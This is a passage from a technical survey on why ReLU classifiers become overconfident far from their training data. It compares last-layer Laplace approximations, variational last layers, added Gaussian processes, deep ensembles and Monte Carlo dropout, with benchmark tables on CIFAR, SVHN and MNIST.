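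### How much the premises matter

The theorem requires a Gaussian with some variance in every direction, but the Gaussian does not have to come from Bayes' rule. Kristiadi and colleagues also tried one with equal variance in all directions. On toy problems, it kept confidence below 1 far from the data, but its uncertainty near the data did not follow the data's shape the way it does when the Gaussian's covariance comes from the curvature.

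A second version of the theorem uses a Gaussian distribution over the weights of every layer. The logit is not jointly linear in all of these weights, so the proof replaces the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. The last-layer version does not need this step, because the logit is exactly linear in the last layer's weights.

Both proofs cover only two classes, and Kristiadi and colleagues test more classes only in experiments. For the last layer, the argument about shares suggests that the result also holds for more classes. If the features keep growing, each sampled network's probability for the class with the largest slope approaches 1, and a Gaussian with variance in every direction gives every class some chance of having the largest slope. That chance can be tiny, and the experiments with more than two classes averaged over only 100 samples, which will usually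 miss a class that has the largest slope in one sample out of a thousand.

### Choosing the prior variance

Raising σ₀² lowers confidence on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs. As σ₀² approaches zero, the Gaussian shrinks to a point and confidence approaches that of the plain network. A very large σ₀² gives cautious predictions far from the training data but makes the network underconfident on real data. Choosing the σ₀² that best predicts held-out labels doesn't ensure caution far from the training data, because the held-out examples lie close to it.

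Kristiadi and colleagues therefore use noise as well. They pick the σ₀² that minimises

−[average of log p_y(x) over held-out labelled images] − 0.25 × [average entropy of the prediction on noise images]

Entropy is highest for a uniform prediction, so the second term rewards uncertainty on noise. This rule adjusts only one number to the noise, whereas CEDA and ACET adjust millions of weights. But the method still uses outliers, and its main test uses the same kind of noise, scaled up.

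In that test, each two-class problem consisted of the two classes that were hardest for a network to tell apart, and the noise was scaled by 100. On CIFAR-10, MMC on the noise fell from 98.9% to 50.6%, almost exactly the 50% of a uniform prediction, and AUROC rose from 11.3% to 99.5%. With temperature scaling instead, MMC on the noise was 97.6%. The Gaussian also lowered confidence on real test images, from 96.3% to 76.4% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.5% to 66.7% on CIFAR-100.

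### Ten classes: scaled noise and real outliers

With ten classes, confidence on real images fell much less. The table compares the last-layer method with a Kronecker-factored Laplace approximation over all layers. The noise is scaled by 2,000, and LSUN is a set of scene photographs.

| | Plain | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 classifier** | | | |
| MMC on CIFAR-10 | 97.1% | 92.8% | 86.5% |
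| MMC on scaled noise | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% |
| MMC on SVHN | 62.5% | 45.9% | 43.0% |
| MMC on LSUN | 74.5% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| AUROC against SVHN | 95.8% | 96.4% | 94.8% |
| AUROC against LSUN | 91.9% | 92.7% | 92.2% |
| Seconds to fit | – | 23.0 | 78.1 |
| Seconds to predict the test set | 1.2 | 1.7 | 151.0 |
| **MNIST classifier** | | | |
| MMC on MNIST | 99.2% | 98.4% | 92.9% |
| MMC on scaled noise | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% |

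The last-layer method works very well on scaled noise for CIFAR-10, and on CIFAR-100 it lowers MMC from 99.5% to 5.9%. On MNIST it has almost no effect. Kristiadi and colleagues suspect that the eigenvalues of the covariance were too small, perhaps because of the architecture or the training procedure. The MNIST result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only that the limit is below 1, so a user has to measure the limit for each network.

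On real outliers, confidence drops noticeably, but it separates outliers from familiar images only slightly better than before. AUROC rises by less than a point for both outlier sets, and temperature scaling alone achieves about half of that gain on SVHN. Most of the drop in confidence therefore comes from the predictions becoming less confident in general. That can still be useful, since on CIFAR-10 it made the probabilities on familiar images as well calibrated as temperature scaling did.

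The method does not protect against attacks within the pixel range. Kristiadi and colleagues altered noise images by up to 0.3 per pixel to maximise the plain CIFAR-10 network's confidence. On these images, the last-layer method still had an MMC of 99.7% and an AUROC of 9.1%.

The last-layer Gaussian combines well with outlier exposure, which lowers confidence on realistic outlier images but doesn't change the limiting confidence far from the training data. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with outlier exposure had an MMC of 10.8% on house numbers and 99.1% on scaled noise. Adding the Gaussian cut the MMC on scaled noise to 25.0% and barely changed it on house numbers, where it was 10.9%. The combination was less successful on CIFAR-100, where AUROC against scaled noise reached only 64.5%.

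The last-layer method predicts quickly because it runs the hidden layers once per image and samples only the final logits. The all-layer version draws a new network for each sample and took about 90 times as long to predict, even though it used 20 samples instead of 100.

### Laplace Redux

Daxberger and colleagues compared many versions of the Laplace approximation and released a software library that made the method much easier to use. The library's default is a last-layer approximation with Kronecker factors, fitted after training. In their tests, this usually did better than treating all the weights of a finished network as uncertain, which tended to underfit. Diagonal covariances, which ignore correlations between weights, did significantly worse than Kronecker factors.

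The default also chooses the prior variance differently, by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training labels averaged over weights drawn from the prior. This is convenient because it needs neither noise nor held-out data. But like the rule based on held-out labels, it uses only familiar inputs, so it does not account for how close predictions get to uniform in the limit far from the training data.

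On several sets of outliers, a plain CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 76.1% and an average AUROC of 92.1%. The default Laplace approximation lowered confidence to 69.0%, with an AUROC of 92.2%, and a version with a full covariance lowered it to 55.7%, with an AUROC of 92.4%. A deep ensemble, which averages several separately trained networks, was more confident than the full-covariance version, at 65.4%, but detected outliers better, with an AUROC of 94.0%. The ensemble also needed several times more computation than the plain network, while the Laplace approximation needed almost no more.

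### Learning the Gaussian during training

Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, learn the Gaussian together with the rest of the network. Write m_k and v_k for the mean and variance of class k's logit. The loss on an example of class y is

log Σ_k exp(m_k + v_k/2) − m_y

Without the variances, this term is the ordinary cross-entropy. Since variance raises the loss, training on this term alone would shrink the Gaussian to a point. A second term keeps the Gaussian spread out by penalising its divergence from the prior. Neither term requires sampling during training, and the extra computation grows with the square of the number of features. The 2020 theorem applies to any Gaussian with variance in every direction, so it also covers a two-class network of this kind.

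Harrison and colleagues compared the methods on a Wide ResNet, a larger network than the one in the 2020 experiments. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy on familiar images.

| | Plain | Last-layer Laplace | Variational last layer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 classifier** | | | | |
| AUROC against SVHN | 94.6% | 96.5% | 96.9% | 94.7% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 89.8% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
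| Calibration error | 0.028 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.011 |
| **CIFAR-100 classifier** | | | | |
| AUROC against SVHN | 79.9% | 83.4% | 84.9% | 81.2% |
| AUROC against CIFAR-10 | 79.5% | 81.1% | 79.1% | 81.4% |
| Calibration error | 0.107 | 0.210 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

Both last-layer methods improve results on house numbers by 2 to 5 points but make little difference on near-OOD data. On CIFAR-100, the Laplace approximation doubled the calibration error, while the variational version more than halved it. Fitting the variational layer to an already trained CIFAR-10 network barely improved AUROC, so much of the layer's benefit there seems to come from training the features along with it.

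The memory needed grows with the number of classes, because each class has its own covariance matrix. With 1,000 classes and 2,048 features, storing these matrices would take about two billion numbers. In a benchmark of uncertainty methods, *probly* (Hofman, Damke et al., 2026) uses full covariances for CIFAR-10 but only diagonal ones for ImageNet.

### Uncertainty that the last layer leaves out

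A last-layer method computes the mean and variance of each logit from the features alone. If the hidden layers map an image of an unfamiliar animal to the same features as an image of a dog, both images get the same prediction, regardless of which Gaussian is used for the last layer's weights. This is an extreme case of feature collapse, the mapping of distinct inputs to nearly the same features, which helps explain the small gains on realistic outliers. Scaled noise is easier to detect because its features are very large, which increases the variance of the logits.

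*CLAPS* (2025) separates the two cases in a regression problem with synthetic data. Some shifted inputs were far from the training data in both input space and feature space, while others were far away only in input space. For the second group, prediction errors changed substantially but the last-layer uncertainty remained modest. A 2026 survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, likewise lists last-layer Laplace as overconfident unless something constrains the features. *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) makes the related objection that variational last layers can express uncertainty only around decision boundaries that are linear in the features.

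Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026), in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, estimate how much uncertainty the earlier layers would add if their weights were also treated as uncertain. They start from the gradient of the output with respect to all the earlier weights, which measures how sensitive the output is to those weights. They fit a matrix A that predicts this gradient from the last layer's features, then replace the prior covariance I with I + AᵀA. They prove that the resulting variance is never lower than that of a standard Bayesian last layer. Predictions take about the same amount of compute.

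On CIFAR-10, this raised AUROC from 88% to 91% against SVHN and from 62% to 65% against CIFAR-100. Last-layer Laplace scored 84% and 55% in the same test, far below its results in the table above. The network in this test was a much weaker classifier than the Wide ResNet, with a cross-entropy of 0.57 on test images compared with 0.13. This suggests that a Bayesian last layer depends heavily on the quality of its input features. The correction also works through those features, so it cannot separate two inputs that the network maps to the same point.

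Even with a Gaussian on the last layer's weights, the standard deviation of the logit grows only in proportion to the features. The network's confidence far from the data can approach a lower limit, but that limit is generally still above the confidence of a uniform prediction. To guarantee a uniform prediction in the limit, the standard deviation must grow faster than the mean, which it cannot do with a Gaussian on the weights of a finite set of ReLU features.

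## Adding a Gaussian process whose variance outgrows the logits

A Gaussian on the weights keeps the limiting confidence below 1. *Mixtures of Laplace Approximations for Improved Post-Hoc Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) extended this result to any number of classes for networks without offsets. In *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig attribute the remaining overconfidence to a network's finite number of ReLU features. They add infinitely many more, with kinks ever farther from the data, and prove that confidence then tends to 1/K for K classes. The extra features need no training because a Gaussian process represents all of them in one short formula.

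A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function gives the expected value at each input. A kernel k(x, x′) gives the covariance between the values at x and x′, so k(x, x) is the variance at x.

### Infinitely many ReLUs give cubic variance

The construction starts with a single input x:

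1. Place n ReLUs along the positive axis, with their kinks at evenly spaced points c between 0 and some maximum C. Each one computes ReLU(x − c), which is zero up to c and rises with slope 1 after it.
2. Multiply each ReLU by an independent Gaussian weight with mean 0 and variance σ²C/n, and add up the results. The weights shrink as n grows, which keeps the total variance finite.
3. Let n tend to infinity. The variance at a positive x becomes σ² times the integral of (x − c)² from c = 0 to c = x, which is σ²x³/3. Kinks beyond x contribute nothing, so C can go to infinity too.
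4. Add a mirror image of the whole arrangement for negative inputs. The variance is then σ²|x|³/3 everywhere.

The result is the double-sided cubic spline kernel. For 0 ≤ x ≤ x′, its covariance is σ²(x²x′/2 − x³/6), and it is 0 for inputs on opposite sides of zero.

The variance grows with the cube of distance because the number of active ReLUs keeps increasing. If the kinks stopped at x = 10, the variance would be the same up to that point, but at x = 1,000 it would be 9.9 million σ² instead of 333 million σ², and from there on it would grow roughly with the square of x. The same applies to a trained ReLU network, because along any ray there is a point beyond which it has no more kinks.

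For an input with N coordinates, Kristiadi and colleagues average the one-dimensional kernels:

k(x, x) = σ²/(3N) × (|x₁|³ + … + |x_N|³)

A product of the kernels would give no variance at all if a single coordinate were zero.

### Why the process can be added after training

Fitting a Gaussian process normally involves inverting a matrix with one row per training example. For 50,000 images, that matrix would have 2.5 billion entries. The cubic spline kernel avoids the inversion because it is almost zero near the origin. If the data are centred and scaled so that no coordinate exceeds 0.1 in size, the covariance between any two training inputs is at most σ²/3,000.

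Kristiadi and colleagues add a function drawn from the process to each logit of a network that already has a Gaussian on its weights. In principle, the training labels update the distributions of both the weights and the added function. The function is practically zero at every training input, though, so the labels provide almost no information about its values elsewhere, and its distribution stays as it was. The mean logits shift only by a correction that depends on the network's remaining errors on the training data, which are small for a well-trained network. The method therefore reduces to adding k(x, x) to the variance of each logit.

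### The limit is uniform for any number of classes

With more than two classes, the probit formula divides each mean logit m_k by √(1 + πv_k/8), where v_k is its variance, and then applies the softmax. As an input is scaled up by α, m_k grows at most in proportion to α, while v_k now grows with α³. The adjusted logits therefore shrink to zero at least as fast as 1/√α, and the predicted probability of each of the K classes approaches 1/K.

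The theorem is about this approximation, but the limit is the same without it if the Gaussian covers only the last layer. Far enough from the training data, the random amounts added to the logits are much larger than any difference between the network's own logits. These amounts are independent and have the same variance, so every class is equally likely to have the largest logit.

The guarantee requires only mild assumptions. PreLoad and ProoD need some hidden feature to keep growing along the ray, whereas this kernel works directly on the input and grows cubically along the ray through any nonzero input. The guarantee also needs no outlier data.

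But confidence falls slowly. In the earlier two-class example, the logit's mean was 3α and its variance was about 4α², and confidence levelled off at 0.92. Adding 0.1α³ to the variance gives a confidence of 0.89 at scale 10, 0.62 at scale 1,000 and 0.51 at scale 100,000. The cubic term only matches the quadratic one at scale 40. A larger σ² would make confidence fall at smaller scales, but it would also add more variance on the training data.

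Kristiadi and colleagues tested the limit on noise images scaled by 2,000. For CIFAR-10 classifiers, adding the process lowered average confidence from 64.5% to 29.9% with a Laplace approximation over all layers, and from 63.5% to 29.3% with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to the weights that training passes through. For SVHN classifiers, average confidence with the process added was 27.5% under both methods.

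Most of the gap between these figures and the uniform 10% comes from averaging only ten samples. Far from the data, each sample gives nearly all the probability to one class, so the average is roughly the fraction of samples that pick each class. If ten samples each pick one of ten classes at random, the most frequently picked class gets 27.5% of them on average. Getting confidence near 10% requires many more samples or the probit formula.

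### Extending the process to hidden layers

The cubic growth of the variance hardly matters for valid images. If an image's brightest pixel is 0.8, the image can be scaled by at most 1.25 before that pixel reaches the limit of 1, and this does not quite double k(x, x). A photograph of an unfamiliar object has pixel values similar to those of the training images, so the kernel gives it about the same variance.

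Kristiadi and colleagues therefore apply the kernel to the hidden layers as well, where an unfamiliar image may lie farther from the training data:

1. Run the trained network once on the input and record the activations of each layer.
2. Standardise each activation with its mean and standard deviation over the training set.
3. Compute the kernel for each layer, with a separate σ² per layer, and add the results to get one variance.
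4. For each set of weights drawn from the network's Gaussian, add an independent random number with this variance to every logit. Then average the softmax probabilities.

The extra computation is small compared with running several sampled networks. The uniform limit still holds because the input layer remains in the sum.

Standardised activations are typically about one standard deviation from zero, so the process has a negligible effect on familiar images only if each σ² is small. One way to choose the σ² values is to maximise the probability of held-out labels. This favours small values, because extra variance mostly hurts confident, correct predictions. The other way also rewards uniform predictions on noise, which Kristiadi and colleagues made by shuffling and blurring training images.

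For CIFAR-10, tuning σ² on held-out labels alone gave a value of 0.0036 at the input layer, while tuning with noise gave 47. For an image whose pixels are all one standard deviation from their means, that layer adds a variance of 0.001 with the first value and 16 with the second. The assumption that the Gaussian process vanishes near the training data therefore fails when σ² is tuned with noise.

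### Results on ordinary outliers and the cost in calibration

The base model in these tests was a last-layer Laplace approximation. FPR@95 is an average over five sets of outliers.

| | Plain | Last-layer Laplace | With process, tuned on labels | With process, tuned with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **FPR@95** | | | | |
| MNIST | 28.2% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
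| SVHN | 17.8% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |
| **Calibration error** | | | | |
| MNIST | 5.4% | 14.0% | 15.8% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.9% | 2.8% | 3.6% | 12.5% |
| SVHN | 13.3% | 12.9% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6.4% | 4.7% | 5.7% | 15.8% |

Tuning on labels worsens calibration by about a point and barely helps on CIFAR-10. Tuning with noise helps more but makes the classifier underconfident. Its average confidence on CIFAR-10 test images fell from 93.4% to 85.9%, although it still classified 94.3% of them correctly.

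Most of the gains come from noise and greyscale pictures. For the MNIST classifier tuned with noise, FPR@95 fell from 99.7% to zero on uniform noise and from 19.1% to zero on pictures of clothing, but only from 23.3% to 21.7% on handwritten letters. For the CIFAR-100 classifier, FPR@95 fell from 58.6% to 38.7% on greyscale clothing and from 47.0% to 29.6% on uniform noise, but rose slightly on colour photographs, for example from 77.4% to 79.7% on house numbers. The results for the separate outlier sets do not quite average to the figures in the table.

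Tuning on more realistic outliers did not reliably help. When small ImageNet images replaced noise, average FPR@95 improved slightly for SVHN and CIFAR-100. For CIFAR-10 it rose to 39.5%, worse than without the Gaussian process, and calibration error reached 20.3%. One number per layer is not enough to separate a familiar photograph from an unfamiliar one that lies close to it.

### Deep kernel learning

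Deep kernel learning, an older way to combine the two models, replaces the last layer with a Gaussian process on the network's features. The network and the Gaussian process train together, so the method cannot simply be added to a classifier that is already trained.

*Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* tests deep kernel learning on noise scaled by 2,000. Average confidence was 58.6% for MNIST, 56.5% for CIFAR-10, 48.6% for SVHN and 43.1% for CIFAR-100, compared with at least 98.7% for plain networks. Deep kernel learning did much better than last-layer Laplace on MNIST, where Laplace stayed at 99.9%, but worse on the other three datasets, where Laplace's confidence fell to between 5.9% and 27.5%. Results on realistic outliers were uneven. With house numbers as the outliers, AUROC was 98.6% for the CIFAR-10 classifier, above the plain network's 95.8%,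 but only 63.1% for the CIFAR-100 classifier, below the plain network's 78.8%.

The cubic process can also be added to deep kernel learning. In the later paper's version of the noise test, adding it lowered confidence from 46.4% to 22.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.1% to 22.1% on SVHN.

### Infinite width alone does not suffice

Infinite width alone does not give a ReLU network the right variance. The standard Gaussian process for an infinitely wide ReLU network uses the first-order arc-cosine kernel of Cho and Saul, and its features have the form ReLU(w·x) with random weights w. Scaling x by α multiplies every feature by α, so the variance grows only with α², however many features there are.

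*Periodic Activation Functions Induce Stationarity* (Meronen, Trapp and Solin, 2021) points out that the nonlinearity of the first-order arc-cosine kernel is concentrated around the origin. The cubic spline kernel's variance grows faster because its features have new kinks at every distance from the origin. Higher-order arc-cosine kernels also grow faster than α², but Kristiadi and colleagues reject them because their features are no longer ReLUs.

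Meronen and colleagues instead replace the ReLU with a periodic function, such as a sine or a triangle wave. In the limit of infinite width, a Bayesian network with these activations becomes a Gaussian process with a stationary kernel, one that depends only on the difference between two inputs. Away from the data, such a process returns to its prior. If the prior treats all classes alike, the prediction becomes uniform even though the variance stays bounded, because the mean logits also stop growing. The earlier *Stationary Activations for Uncertainty Calibration in Deep Learning* (2020) derived activations that behave this way only within a limited area around the origin. Both approaches require training a network with unusual activations.

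### Later methods keep the mean but bound the variance

Recent work has returned to adding a Gaussian process to a trained network, mostly to get useful uncertainty estimates near the data with little extra computation. Ortega, Rodriguez-Santana and Hernández-Lobato (2024), in *Fixed-Mean Gaussian Processes for Post-hoc Bayesian Deep Learning*, fix the mean of the process to the network's output and learn only the variance. They argue that methods that replace the last layer, such as SNGP (a distance-aware relative of deep kernel learning), often reduce accuracy.

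In the theory of Ortega and colleagues, the mean can match the network to any desired precision, but only on a bounded set of inputs. Outside that set, the mean would eventually return to zero. In practice, they use the network's output as the mean everywhere. With their example kernel, the squared exponential, the variance never exceeds a constant. The gaps between a ReLU network's mean logits still grow without limit, so confidence tends to 1 again.

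GAPA, introduced by Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026), has the same problem. It puts a Gaussian process on the activations inside the network, an idea that *Post-Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Pre-Trained Neural Networks via Activation-Level Gaussian Processes* (2025) introduced. GAPA stores a compressed set of training activations, gives each new activation a variance that rises with distance from the 50 nearest stored points, and passes these variances forward to the logits. Its kernel is also a squared exponential, so the variance stops rising once an activation is far from all the stored points.

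Near the data, GAPA works well for the amount of computation it needs. Bergna and colleagues tested it on four CIFAR-10 classifiers, with images of house numbers as outliers. On the two deepest networks, it raised AUROC from 88.5% to 93.1% (ResNet-44) and from 92.4% to 95.3% (ResNet-56). Last-layer Laplace reached 89.5% and 93.4%. VaLLA, a more elaborate Laplace method, reached 92.8% and 96.0%, but took 273 and 364 seconds to process the test data, compared with about 3 seconds for GAPA.

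## Whether deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout remove the problem

Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both estimate uncertainty by comparing the predictions of several networks. A deep ensemble consists of networks with the same architecture, usually five or ten, each trained with different random starting weights and a different order of training examples. Its prediction is the average of their class probabilities.

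Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Dropout switches off a random selection of units, often half of them, at every training step so that the network can't rely on any single unit. Practitioners normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on, passes each input through the network several times with a new random selection for each pass, and averages the results.

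*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) treats the members of an ensemble as samples from the distribution of networks that training can produce. On this view, an ensemble approximates the same kind of Bayesian average as a Gaussian distribution over the weights does, but its members can differ in every layer.

### Far from the data, the average is a vote count

Each member of a deep ensemble is a ReLU network, so the theorem of Hein and colleagues applies to it. The theorem also applies to every pass of Monte Carlo dropout, because switching off some units of a ReLU network leaves a smaller ReLU network.

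Far out along almost any ray, each member therefore assigns nearly all its probability to one class, as the networks drawn from a Gaussian on the weights do. The average probability of a class then approaches the share of members that predict it.

Suppose an ensemble has three members and there are two classes, with logit gaps of 0.5α, 0.3α and −0.2α at scale α. The average probability of the class that two members favour is 0.55 at scale 1 and 0.69 at scale 10, and it approaches 2/3 as α grows further. Averaging the logits instead would not help, because the average gap is 0.2α and the confidence would again tend to 1.

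With five members and ten classes, the limiting confidence can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The minimum, 0.2, is twice the uniform value and occurs only if all five members predict different classes. Even if every member predicted a class at random, the limit would average 0.36. If all the members predict the same class, the limit is 1, and the ensemble is as overconfident as a single network.

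Adding members makes lower confidence possible but not likely. Suppose 90% of training runs would produce a network that predicts "dog" far from the training data in some direction. The probability that five independent members all predict "dog" there is 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. A very large ensemble would have a confidence of 0.9, which is still far from that of a uniform prediction.

### Why members tend to vote the same way

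Far from the training data, two ensemble members predict different classes in a given direction only if different classes have the largest slope in their outermost regions. The training loss doesn't encourage such differences, since it depends only on predictions at the training examples. Any disagreement far from the data comes from random starting weights and data order, while the shared data and architecture tend to make the members' functions similar.

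For example, if two classes in the plane lie to the left and right of the origin, every ensemble member learns a roughly vertical boundary. If these boundaries are straight lines through the origin and tilt at most 10° from vertical, the members can disagree only in two 20° wedges. In the other 89% of directions, they all predict the same class, and the ensemble's confidence tends to 1 with distance from the origin.

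*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which studies networks that stand in for engineering simulations, notes that neither an ensemble nor dropout explicitly compares an input with the training data. The user has to check by experiment whether members respond differently to unfamiliar inputs. If members are highly correlated, the estimated uncertainty is low even when their shared prediction is wrong.

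This happens in practice with graph neural networks, which make predictions about connected items. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found that separately trained ensemble members converge to very similar functions. When the inputs shifted away from the training data, errors grew but the members still largely agreed, and ensembling improved the log-likelihood loss by less than 3%.

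Dropout has a further limitation because all its passes use the same trained weights. Ulmer and Cinà cite evidence that such methods tend to stay near a single solution, while ensemble members often reach different ones.

### Other uncertainty scores level off too

Confidence is not the only score that an ensemble provides, and one might hope that a measure of disagreement would keep rising with distance. Ulmer and Cinà proved that three common alternatives also settle to constants when one feature of the input grows without limit:

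- *Entropy* of the averaged prediction, −Σ p_k log p_k.
- *Class variance*, the variance of each class's probability across members, averaged over the classes.
- *Mutual information*, the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the members' own predictions. It is zero if all members make the same prediction, even an uncertain one, so many researchers use it to measure disagreement.

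The theorem assumes that every member meets the condition used for a single network, that the matrix V has no zero entries in the outer region. Each member's probabilities then converge, and so do the three scores, which depend only on those probabilities.

If every member becomes certain, the vote shares determine the constants. For five members and ten classes, using natural logarithms, they are:

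| Votes | Confidence | Entropy | Mutual information | Class variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All for one class | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Four to one | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.032 |
| Three to two | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.048 |
| All different | 0.2 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0.080 |

When every member is certain, each has an entropy of zero, so the entropy of the averaged prediction equals the mutual information. If the members also all predict the same class, every uncertainty score takes its lowest possible value.

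Uncertainty scores that level off can still be useful if they settle at a high enough level. The constant prediction could be uniform, for example, and an ensemble whose members disagreed in every distant region would detect far-away inputs well. The theorem shows that distance alone cannot keep raising the scores, but it doesn't determine the level at which they settle. Ulmer and Cinà accept that detection could succeed with sufficiently diverse members, but leave open how that level depends on diversity.

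They illustrated the theorem on the half-moons dataset, two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. Their plots for a single network, Monte Carlo dropout and an ordinary ensemble show large open-ended areas of constant uncertainty, except in strips along decision boundaries, where small movements still change the prediction. A boundary at an angle to the axes is consistent with the theorem, because a point moving parallel to an axis eventually leaves the strip.

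An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, had much smaller areas of constant uncertainty. This supports the view that diversity matters, but the evidence consists of plots of a two-dimensional toy problem.

### Tests on noise and unfamiliar images

The vote-share argument concerns inputs far outside the pixel range, but ensembles and dropout can also fail within it. Meinke and Hein ran a worst-case test around uniform noise on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and their attacks succeeded for 100% of the noise images against an ensemble and 90.5% against dropout. The attack reduced the ensemble's AUROC on uniform noise from 96.6% to 0.0%. Averaging offers little protection here because the attacker can search for an image on which all the members are confident.

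The ensemble's members were trained partly on adversarially altered images. The dropout model made seven passes and used the variance between their outputs as its score. It used a different architecture, VGG, because it was unclear where to put dropout in a residual network. Its test error was 11.7%, compared with 5.6% for the plain network, so its results don't isolate the effect of dropout.

On ordinary outliers, the dropout model did worse than the plain network. Its AUROC was 81.9% against 95.8% on house numbers, and 78.6% against 87.3% on CIFAR-100. The ensemble was also worse than the plain network on house numbers, at 90.3%, but slightly better on CIFAR-100, at 88.2%.

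*An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* also includes deep ensembles among its baselines. The table gives FPR@95, averaged over five outlier sets and for uniform noise alone:

| Training set | One network, average | Ensemble, average | One network, noise | Ensemble, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28.2% | 23.0% | 100% | 100% |
| SVHN | 17.8% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 3.8% |
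| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 26.2% | 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 55.8% | 94.9% |

Ensembles did better than single networks on MNIST and SVHN but clearly worse on CIFAR-10. Nearly all of that deficit comes from the noise outliers. On the other four outlier sets, the single CIFAR-10 network and the ensemble both average about 47%. On CIFAR-100 the ensemble does better, with 69.5% against the single network's 73.2% (lower is better).

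Average confidence on noise was 73.9% for the CIFAR-10 ensemble and 64.7% for the single network. Averaging did not cause the ensemble's overconfidence, because an ensemble's confidence on an input can never exceed the average confidence of its members. The members must therefore have been more confident, on average, than the single network. Confidence on noise can apparently vary a lot between training runs or settings, and averaging five overconfident members does not correct the problem.

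### The case for ensembles, and their cost

Ensembles do much better when inputs are degraded versions of familiar ones. The same experiments included CIFAR-10-C, a set of CIFAR-10 test images with added blur, noise and other corruptions. Averaged over all corruptions, the results were:

| | One network | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.9% | 73.9% | 73.9% | 75.2% |
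| Average confidence | 88.7% | 84.2% | 80.0% | 84.0% |
| Calibration error | 0.226 | 0.147 | 0.080 | 0.110 |

The ensemble is the only method here that improves accuracy. On unaltered CIFAR-100 images, it raised accuracy from 76.7% to 79.5% and cut the calibration error from 6.4% to 1.9%. But last-layer Laplace was better calibrated on the corrupted images, and it requires only one trained network.

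*Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) offers an explanation for why ensembles work well. It separates the uncertainty caused by randomness in training from the uncertainty caused by having drawn one particular training set. An ensemble measures the first kind, which was larger in the paper's tests. The paper therefore suggests that adding ensemble members may reduce predictive uncertainty more than collecting more data would.

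An ensemble of five networks needs about five times the storage of a single network and about five times the computation for training and prediction. Monte Carlo dropout avoids the additional training and storage but needs one forward pass for each dropout sample. Neither method guarantees an upper limit on confidence that is less than 1.

### Disagreement shrinks as networks grow

Several studies since 2024 have found that ensemble members disagree less as they get larger. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, used mutual information to measure disagreement in ensembles of ten fully connected networks and in dropout with 30 passes, varying the width of the networks and the number of training images. On CIFAR-10, disagreement was low for large networks trained on few images, even though such networks can fit their training data in many ways and so would be expected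 to disagree most.

As a result, mutual information was worse than chance at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, both for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot of data. Large networks trained on a lot of data still detected the house numbers well.

Kirsch found a similar decline by grouping networks. He trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, divided them into smaller ensembles, and used mutual information to measure the disagreement between these ensembles. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, mutual information on images of house numbers shrank and detection slowly got worse. This is expected, because averages of many networks vary less than single networks do. Grouping does not change the average over all 24 networks, so it affects only scores based on disagreement, not the overall confidence.

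Kirsch suggests that a wide network is an implicit ensemble, whose layers average over many internal parts. Ten sub-networks that he extracted from a single wide digit classifier disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks, though he notes that this doesn't prove the hypothesis. The loss of disagreement doesn't always harm detection. For digit classifiers, AUROC against pictures of clothing rose slightly with width, although mutual information fell.

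Even if a wide network does act as an implicit ensemble, it would not produce separate predictions that could disagree far from the data. An explicit ensemble averages its members' probabilities, whereas the parts of a wide network combine into a single set of logits before the softmax.

Kirsch also points to the theory of infinitely wide networks, in which training can lead to the same function from any starting weights, but only if the random function the network computes before training is negligible. Otherwise, part of that random function survives away from the training data. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) covers both cases with theorems. If the training objective determines the prediction completely, disagreement vanishes as training continues, even though the model's lack of knowledge remains. If it does not, disagreement reflects the random starting weights,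 on a scale that a training setting controls. Disagreement can therefore be large or small for reasons unrelated to how unfamiliar an input is.

Disagreement between ensemble members may not fall to zero with more data. *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studies networks pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data. Disagreement between separately trained copies fell quickly with more pretraining data and then flattened, and full-size ensembles still outperformed their members.

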